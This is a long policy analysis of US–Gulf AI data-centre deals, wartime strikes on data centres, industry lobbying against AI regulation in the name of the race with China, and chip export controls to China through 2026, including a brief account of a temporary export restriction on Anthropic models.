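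CNAS also wanted the most advanced training to remain in the United States and its closest allies, and partners elsewhere to get less powerful computing. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus seems to meet that standard. Epoch AI expects it to have the computing power of about 2 million H100s in early 2028, compared with 5.1 million at OpenAI's New Mexico site by the end of that year. But if all 5 GW of the campus held similar chips, it would have the computing power of about 10 million H100s, twice as much as the New Mexico site. The UAE has offered to help pay for American data centres of equal size, which would keep the United States ahead in total, but Abu Dhabi would still have one of the largest concentrations of AI chips in the world, and G42 would probably own many of them.

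The UAE's government gives people reason to worry about that. The Intercept notes that the country bans political parties and that Freedom House gives it 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. In 2019 the New York Times reported that Emirati officials were spying on users of a messaging app called ToTok, and a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab later traced the app to Tahnoun through G42.

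Refusing the sale would not have ended this kind of surveillance, because a government can read its citizens' messages without a gigawatt of chips. But more computing power would make the surveillance cheaper and let AI do more of the reading. Dario Amodei fears this in China, and his reasoning also applies to a monarchy friendly to the US.

Tahnoun's roles also create conflicts of interest. He controls the company building OpenAI's data centre and chairs a fund that invests in OpenAI, while advising the UAE's president on national security. If OpenAI found that an Emirati agency was misusing its models, it would have to confront both its data centre provider and one of its shareholders.

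The American side also had a conflict of interest. In the spring of 2025, while the UAE was seeking chips, MGX arranged to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by Trump's family. No public evidence shows that the chips were a reward, but the president's family stood to earn money from the arrangement, which makes it harder to trust the administration's judgement of the national interest.

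### War reaches the data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia sites. On 21 July Iran struck the Bahrain site again, saying that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence. The United States attacked an Iranian data centre in return. CNN reported that the two countries had hit at least five data centres between them by early August.

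Cloud companies keep copies of data in separate buildings so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't destroy it. That protection can fail when an enemy hits several buildings in the same region. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reported that Amazon said the strikes had permanently destroyed some customer data. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that in mid-September the company still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the UAE. Insurance for data centres has become much more expensive, and some insurers won't cover certain risks.

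Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran. In April Iran's armed forces released a video purporting to show Stargate UAE's location. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters (carried by The Straits Times) that Emirati officials are revising their plans for the 5 GW campus, which will probably become a network of data centres across the country. The officials are considering underground halls, facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and interceptors against drones and missiles. Reuters could not determine how close they were to a final plan. G42 says work is going as planned.

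OpenAI has been more cautious than its public statements suggest. In September it told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported, in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), that the company had still not signed a lease for the site, where it had planned to take a fifth of the campus's eventual capacity. According to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had paused the plan after the damage to other data centres. Epoch AI reported that construction was still under way in November.

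The war exposed a risk that supporters of the deals had left out. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made investment in these sites a test of loyalty and then used the sites for military purposes, which turned them into targets. This is probably part of the explanation, since Iran named American companies on its list and gave Amazon's military work as its reason for the second attack on Bahrain. But Iran also attacked refineries and tourist attractions, so data centres would have been in some danger whoever had supplied the chips.

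The damage strengthens the case for keeping the most important training in the United States. A company can usually move ordinary cloud customers to another region within days or weeks, but a lab that lost a large training site would have much more trouble finding as many spare chips elsewhere.

### Amodei's memo

Anthropic turned down Saudi investors in 2024 on national security grounds, according to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025). That same year, however, an Emirati investment firm was able to buy part of the 8% of Anthropic that had belonged to the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors.

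In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He thought that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it.

Amodei acknowledged that the investments would enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule for a business to follow, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He also expected investors to gain "some soft power". A company that hopes a fund will invest in its next round will find it harder to refuse the fund a favour.

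He proposed keeping the deals "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors would gain no leverage over the company. He doubted that this would be easy, because the largest sums might come only with further concessions. He dismissed the expected charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who didn't understand the issues.

In the published passages, Amodei justifies the decision by pointing to American competitors rather than China. He described a "race to the bottom" in which labs gained an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He would have preferred all of them to stay out, but without an agreement to do so, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". In the race model of Armstrong et al., teams cut their precautions for the same reason.

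To turn this into an argument about protecting democracies, Amodei would need to show that they are safer with Anthropic at the frontier and that Anthropic couldn't stay there without Gulf money. The second claim was plausible in July 2025 but became much less plausible in 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion and put $95 billion into it in two rounds. If MGX's share was as small as The Intercept supposes, Anthropic could have refused it and still raised nearly as much, but it accepted MGX's money in both rounds.

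The Intercept concludes that Anthropic has a double standard. Matthew Tokson, a law professor who supports tighter limits on chip exports, told the publication that the UAE's use of AI surveillance resembles China's, and that Anthropic's arguments about authoritarianism look more cynical than sincere.

Amodei has a reasonable defence. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will control powerful AI, and a small shareholder doesn't control the company's models. A ruler who owns a gigawatt of chips comes closer to that control. By this standard, OpenAI's data centre should worry him more than Anthropic's investors do, and he can take the money without contradicting himself. But internet records reviewed by The Intercept suggest that staff at G42 and MGX can use Claude, so the relationship may already be more than financial. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper on authoritarian AI also doesn't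 mention the company's Emirati shareholder, which readers would want to know about.

### OpenAI's democratic AI

OpenAI makes a more ambitious public claim, that it is helping foreign governments build on what it calls democratic AI. It launched OpenAI for Countries for this purpose in May 2025, two weeks before it announced Stargate UAE, and the UAE became the programme's first partner. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. An authoritarian government running American AI also looks very much like a third option, which Altman had ruled out in 2024. He wrote then that there was "no third option" besides AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments.

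The partnership became more concrete on 2 November 2026, when Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Under one, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules, starting with food imports. Under another, the sovereign investor Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments. A G42 subsidiary will also spend five years bringing the models to Emirati government offices, businesses and schools.

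None of this is repressive, and faster permits would be useful to people under any kind of government. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, which is a sensible way to protect importers from software mistakes. But these safeguards don't give dissidents the protection from officials that OpenAI promises in its definition of democratic AI. To support that promise, OpenAI would have to ban the use of its models for political surveillance, check that the government complied, and be ready to withdraw the models if it did not. Checking may be harder because the permit system runs on chips in data centres inside the UAE.

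The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that Emiratis are better off with an American model than with a Chinese one trained to avoid subjects that Beijing censors, and that OpenAI could cut off a government that abused its service. The second point depends on whether OpenAI can afford to lose that government's money. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion when Altman signed the agreements (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Amodei had warned his staff that investors gain soft power in this situation.

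## Opposition to regulation, 2023–2026

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful AI models. By March 2025, OpenAI wanted a voluntary scheme instead, along with protection from state safety laws, and cited competition with China as a reason for both.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Altman's testimony opened a series of six hearings on AI oversight. Witnesses and senators talked about foreign rivals from the start, but this did not yet rule out binding regulation. Altman wanted any new law to leave room for smaller companies and open-source developers. In July 2023 Dario Amodei warned the same subcommittee that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. Abiri notes that he also argued a pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our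 values".

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from all six hearings, sorting witnesses by the interests they represented and grouping short passages by theme. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism". William Dally of Nvidia, for example, told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values.

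Leach sees a contradiction in witnesses who called AI unstoppable but also thought regulation could stall it. The witnesses could answer that AI will arrive whatever America does, but that America might not get it first. Leach doesn't count how often each theme appeared or compare senators' views before and after the hearings, so the study is better evidence that companies and senators spoke in the same way than that the companies persuaded anyone. It is also unclear how far the industry dominated the witness list, because Leach says ten of sixteen participants represented industry but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses.

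### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, no earlier American proposal had gone that far. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That could have happened only if the law slowed American labs by more than their lead over Chinese labs.

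Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The campaign may have made the veto easier, but his stated reasons don't show that the warning about China persuaded him.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, published 10,068 responses. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta both used R1 to justify policies they had already been lobbying for.

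OpenAI (2025) tied almost all of its requests to China, which it mentioned more than 30 times by Transformer's count. It complained of 781 AI bills proposed in American states that year, and argued that China benefited because states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It asked for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. Companies that voluntarily worked with the government on testing would gain protection from state rules on "frontier model security", of which OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example.

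The point about enforcement is fair. A Californian prosecutor can do little to a developer in Hangzhou that posts its model's weights online. But this difference matters only to the extent that compliance is expensive, and OpenAI gave no estimate of the costs. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, also pointed out that most leading labs, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under President Biden. OpenAI was therefore asking for a new exemption in return for something it had already promised.

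Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. It referred to a "global AI competition" and named China when discussing patents, but justified preemption mainly by the need for a single national framework. Google argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Unlike OpenAI, it accepted federal regulation of specific applications, as Meyer noted.

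Meta's main concern was its freedom to release open-weight models. It told the administration that such models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", and that restricting their export would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention that Chinese military researchers had used Llama. Meta also warned that differing state rules would raise costs and reduce innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

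Anthropic (2025) cited the same Chinese model, R1, as a reason for more government oversight. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. It wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and learn to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. Anthropic said that if the evidence showed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers like itself to test for them.

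| Company | What it tied to China or the AI race | State laws | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost every request | Preemption for companies in a voluntary federal scheme | Protect training as fair use |
| Google | A "global AI competition" in general | Preemption for frontier models | Keep fair use and similar exceptions |
| Meta | Freedom to release open models | Warned of higher compliance costs | Executive order declaring training fair use |
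| Anthropic | Chip controls, model testing and lab security | Not among its main requests | Not among its main requests |

Anthropic had its own interest in a testing requirement, which would have added little to its burden because it already tested its models, while binding competitors that did less. But its position shows that a company can believe America must stay ahead of China and still support rules for itself. When the final plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it but said that transparency standards for developers remained a crucial next step.

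### The copyright argument

OpenAI made its boldest claim about China when discussing copyright. The American doctrine of fair use permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent, and the labs want it to cover model training. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data and American companies lose fair use.

The first half of this argument has support from outside the industry. Sag (2025), a law professor, expects in his submission *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that China would change its law almost at once if copyright got in the way of the Communist Party's AI plans. An American ban on training with copyrighted works would therefore restrict American labs but not Chinese ones.

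However, without fair use, companies could still buy licences for the data. More than 400 film stars and other Hollywood figures told the administration that the labs should do so. Google had already argued that negotiations with rights holders are often unpredictable and lengthy, which is a reasonable complaint when a model is trained on millions of works. But the dispute is then about price and delay, and OpenAI would have to show that licences are expensive enough to make the US lose the race with China, an idea Platformer called absurd.

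The labs can also argue for fair use without invoking China. Sag points out that Japan, Singapore and the European Union have written exceptions for the computer analysis of texts and data into their copyright laws, while the United States and Israel rely on fair use. These countries had ordinary reasons to allow such analysis. The Action Plan did not address fair use, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), but it did favour open models, as Meta had wanted.

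### The failed moratorium

On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said when announcing it that America should beat China through innovation and not burden developers with "European-style regulations". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", much looser regulation than the licensing he had proposed in 2023.

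Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without this moratorium the United States would lose to China. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements on the same theme that year, and its chief executive said state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

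Senators rejected it without disputing that there was a race with China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had said at the hearing that "we want to win against China". She and her colleagues could want the US to win and still think state laws did little to prevent that.

### Does regulation have to slow the leader?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should delay safety rules until it has won the race. He argues that this belief rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

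Abiri disputes the first assumption with figures from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Public rankings tend to overstate Chinese models' abilities, so the real gap was probably wider, but the fall still suggests that a lead is hard to keep. On the third, he argues that a leader who deploys without safeguards creates lasting dangers, such as easier access to biological weapons, in exchange for an advantage that rivals copy within months.

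Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is weaker because most of it comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies try out new products under supervision and cut their authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri offers one figure as early evidence from AI regulation, that 57% of institutional investors see regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but it concerns digital assets.

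These cases show that good design can shorten a review, but a shorter review still takes time. Ten months would be longer than almost every published estimate of America's lead in AI, so the question for any AI rule is how much delay it causes. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which he says raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

### Two per cent in days

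Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates that present safety rules would add 1% to training costs and that later rules would add another 1%. It also estimates that America's tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years.

Suppose that the compute available for training grows at a steady percentage rate, and that a tenfold increase takes *T* days. A rule that raises the cost of training by a fraction *c* then sets a lab back by

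*T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

days. For a 2% increase, the logarithm is about 0.0086, so the delay is just over three days if *T* is one year and just over six if it is two. The same calculation gives the effect of heavier rules:

| Added training cost | Compute advantage afterwards | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 to 1 | 2–3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 15–30 days |
| 100% | 5 to 1 | 4–7 months |
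| Ten rules that each add 10% | 3.9 to 1 | 5–10 months |

A loss of three to six days is too small to detect with any current measure of the gap between the US and China, and it may be an overestimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within about six months of GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth only half a year, losing 2% of compute would shorten the lead by less than two days.

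The 1% cost estimate is the weakest number because it rests on guesses by unnamed people at AI labs. Their guesses may be too low, and lab employees who talk to a writer sympathetic to safety may not be typical.

Delay is also hard to express as a share of cost. If a law made a company wait 30 days for an outside test, the release could slip by 30 days even if the test were free. That is five to ten times the loss calculated for a 2% increase. The company could keep using the model internally and start training the next one, so its customers would feel the delay more than its researchers. The bills Astral Codex Ten examined mostly required companies to test, publish and report, but not to wait for permission. Altman's 2023 licensing scheme could easily have caused longer delays than any of them.

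Astral Codex Ten also considers the case in which its estimate is ten times too low and ten such rules accumulate (the last row of the table). Regulation could then use up the entire American lead. OpenAI's count of 781 bills makes this seem more likely than it is, because most state bills never become law, and many concern particular uses of AI and would add nothing to the cost of training a frontier model.

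Rules about how AI is used raise a different problem, because they could slow the spread of AI through the economy, the area where Beijing's plans are most ambitious. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covers institutions that use AI to make decisions about people, such as schools, hospitals and employers. According to Astral Codex Ten, they must assess their systems every year for discrimination, tell the people affected about the AI, and let them appeal. A small business might decide that using AI isn't worth the trouble, though nobody has measured how much this would slow adoption. The law may still be worth having, since people have good reason to want an explanation when software rejects them for a job.

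The companies' requests therefore seem poorly matched to their argument. OpenAI and Google asked Washington to override state rules on frontier models, which are the less costly ones by this estimate. Concern about China is a better reason to simplify the rules for hospitals and small businesses than to override those on frontier models.

Some safety rules may also help America stay ahead of China. SB 53, the law California adopted in 2025 after SB 1047 failed, requires the largest developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. A stolen model could save a Chinese lab months of work, so preventing one theft would outweigh many delays of a few days. Disclosure gives companies a reason to have defences they can describe in public, though it doesn't stop a spy by itself.

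### China's own rules

Opponents of regulation often assume that Chinese companies face nothing similar. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks wrote that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." By then, China had had binding rules on generative AI for 17 months.

Those rules took effect in August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment, file details of their algorithms with the government, and keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators finished assessing it. The process sped up as companies learned what documents to supply, and Abiri reports that most leading models cleared it within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

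The Chinese government also worries about slowing its companies down. It dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that its leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Sacks was right in a narrow sense, because the Chinese rules deal largely with political content and do not copy Biden's order. They also apply only to products for the public, so a lab can develop a model for its own use without following them.

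Chinese labs came within months of the American frontier while their government was reviewing models before release. This counts against the idea that a country can't compete if it makes companies pass an assessment first, although the labs might have moved faster without the reviews.

At one of the Senate hearings that Leach studied, Rijul Gupta, head of the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Opponents of regulation have therefore cited both China's strict rules and its supposed lack of rules as reasons for America to regulate less. Gupta objected to state control, which is a reasonable concern about censorship but has little bearing on a law that requires tests for dangerous capabilities.

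### The executive order and the 2026 elections

After the moratorium failed, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains". It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, as OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission, which said that preemption would require an act of Congress.

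The industry also put money into the 2026 midterm elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reported that the group had raised more than $100 million to back candidates who share its favourable view of AI and to fight policies it thinks would hand China "global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and the other to support candidates for state office.

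Leading the Future raised at least $100 million, four times what Astral Codex Ten allowed for a lab's tests of catastrophic capabilities. Its donors presumably expect later rules to cost them far more than the present ones, or care about other policies too. Either motive could be sincere, but a voter who hears that a candidate's safety bill would help China has reason to ask which rule the group means and how many days of delay it would cause.

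The make-up of Congress matters to these donors because Congress would have to pass any federal law that overrides state laws. Without one, laws such as SB 53 remain in force unless a court strikes them down or the states repeal them.

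## Chip exports, 2022–2026: who keeps to the argument when it costs them

A typical safety law might delay an American lab by a few days, but unlimited sales of advanced chips to China could remove most of America's advantage in compute. Export policy is therefore a test of whether companies that warn about China still act on the warning when doing so would reduce their sales.

### From the first controls to the H20

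The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia made the H800, on which DeepSeek trained R1, comply by slowing its connections to other chips while leaving most of its processing power intact. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security based the test on processing power instead, which ruled out the H800. It also put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on its list of restricted companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, wherever it takes delivery.

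Nvidia responded with the H20, which has far less processing power but plenty of fast memory. This made it poor for training models, which depends mainly on processing power. But running a finished model depends mainly on memory, and the H20 ran models better than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and restricted exports of some model weights. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that industry and allied governments had protested before that decision, and that exporters were then unsure which parts of the rule still applied.

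That uncertainty may have helped Chinese buyers. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, then announced that it would grant the licences. By October, Chinese regulators had banned domestic companies from buying the chip.

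### The H200 and the rules now in force

Trump refused in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its best Blackwell chip. On 8 December he allowed sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous Hopper generation. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced on 13 January that officials would consider license applications case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

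The arrangement also earned money for the government. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says the easier licensing seemed to apply to chips that had first entered the United States and incurred a 25% tariff. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the rule capped volumes and required independent testing and customer checks. In the rule, BIS called the change necessary to ensure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, which was much the same reason officials had given for banning the chips.

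Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

The day before, BIS had announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

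The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The largest models need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. If data centres report their customers honestly, the rule should stop Chinese labs from training a frontier model on rented chips.

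Exporters also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after officials decided not to enforce it.

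### How much chip sales change the American lead

The most widely cited estimates come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The paper compares how much new compute each country would obtain in 2026. It counts all chips in equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, and assumes that American companies would make 6.89 million of these and Chinese companies 167,000. American customers would get three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and customers in other countries would get the rest.

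With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would therefore add about 5.17 million B300 equivalents, 31 times as many as China. If smugglers diverted 4% of American output, or about 276,000, China's total would rise to 443,000 and the ratio would fall below 12. Astral Codex Ten rounds this to ten. The other scenarios assume that Nvidia could sell the B30A freely:

| Scenario for 2026 | New compute for China, in B300 equivalents | American advantage |
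|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 0.17 million | 31 to 1 |
| No sales, 4% of American output smuggled | 0.44 million | 11–12 to 1 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.3 million | 3.3–4 to 1 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.1 million | 1.7–2.4 to 1 |

The lower figure in each range applies if factories can't expand, so that every chip sent to China is one fewer for everyone else. The 26% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45% applies if Chinese firms stockpile chips as they stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024.

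These ratios compare one year's new chips, not each country's total stock. The Institute for Progress put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at only about five to one in 2025, so a year of heavy sales would reduce the total lead less than the table suggests.

Trump then refused to allow sales of the B30A, so the lowest ratios in the table describe a policy that never took effect. In December the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise for the H200, which he did allow. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, without exports or smuggling, America would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can do faster, less precise arithmetic that the H200 can't, and nobody knew how much American labs would use it. A Chinese lab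 could build an H200 training cluster as capable as an American one for about 50% more money, and Beijing might subsidise the extra cost.

Actual sales were much smaller than the estimates for unlimited exports. At about $30,000 a chip, the quarter's $2.4 billion buys roughly 80,000 H200s, or 320,000 a year if sales continued at that pace. The Carnegie Endowment had argued that the important question was whether China got a few hundred thousand such chips or several million. An H200 has about a quarter of a B300's processing power, so a year of sales at this rate would add around 84,000 B300 equivalents, half of what Chinese companies were expected to make. In the first set of scenarios, that would reduce the American advantage from 11.7 to about 9.8. This rough calculation from a single quarter suggests that licensed sales reduced the American lead less than smuggling, which takes it from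 31 to 11.7.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia during these negotiations, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks also wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips.

The argument makes commercial sense. Engineers who write software for one company's chips have a reason to keep buying them. Every Chinese order that goes to Nvidia helps pay for American research and deprives Huawei of money and complaints that would help it improve. If China will eventually have good chips whatever Washington does, America may gain more from a long period of Chinese dependence than from a temporary shortage.

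The Institute for Progress gives two reasons to doubt this. Huawei has enough customers but too few factories, so Nvidia's sales would add to China's chip supply instead of replacing Huawei's sales. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for Chinese chips, for example by keeping foreign ones out of critical infrastructure, so Huawei would have buyers even if every private company preferred Nvidia.

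Nvidia's argument will be stronger once Huawei can make good chips in quantity, because the two companies will then be competing for the same orders. Huawei doesn't plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Until then, it is easy to exaggerate the risk of losing China's engineers to Huawei, since Chinese labs trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips even after three years of controls.

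China's own policy is also a problem for Sacks, because American sales can't create much dependence if Beijing limits purchases to protect Huawei. In January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy 2026) noted Sacks's view that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. Chinese companies later bought some anyway. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China in which supporters of buying argued that the country needed the best chips to speed up its AI and avoid falling further behind the United States. American opponents of the sales fear this faster progress.

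### The case for refusing

Anthropic's argument for controls starts from the point that Washington can withhold chips from China but can't take away its energy or talent. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra said a country needs energy, talent and compute to lead at the frontier. China keeps at least 80% more generating capacity than it needs at peak, compared with about 15% in American regional grids, and trains far more science and engineering graduates than the United States. But Chhabra said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American designs were made in perhaps a hundred times the quantity.

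He spoke on 2 December 2025, six days before Trump allowed exports of the H200 to China, and asked the administration to block exports of exactly that class of chip. He compared relaxing the controls to letting China join the World Trade Organization. He also cited telecommunications equipment, where in his view Western companies filled the gaps in China's technology until subsidised Chinese firms were strong enough to push them out.

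Dario Amodei had argued in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that cheaper training makes the supply of chips matter more, but neither man established how many months of lead a given number of chips provides. Judging by Moonshot's results with little compute, the controls may gain America less time than the ratios suggest, but they still improve its chances of reaching AGI first.

Supporting controls is a weak test of Anthropic's sincerity, since they fall on Nvidia's sales and on the Chinese labs that compete with Claude.

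### Controls on Anthropic's own models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic itself, ordering it to stop foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models remained available.

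Officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

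The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. He said it had worked closely with the government to address the risks (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). The concern probably wasn't confined to Anthropic, since officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). However, the government imposed the restrictions while Anthropic was suing it over the Pentagon's ban, which might suggest retaliation.

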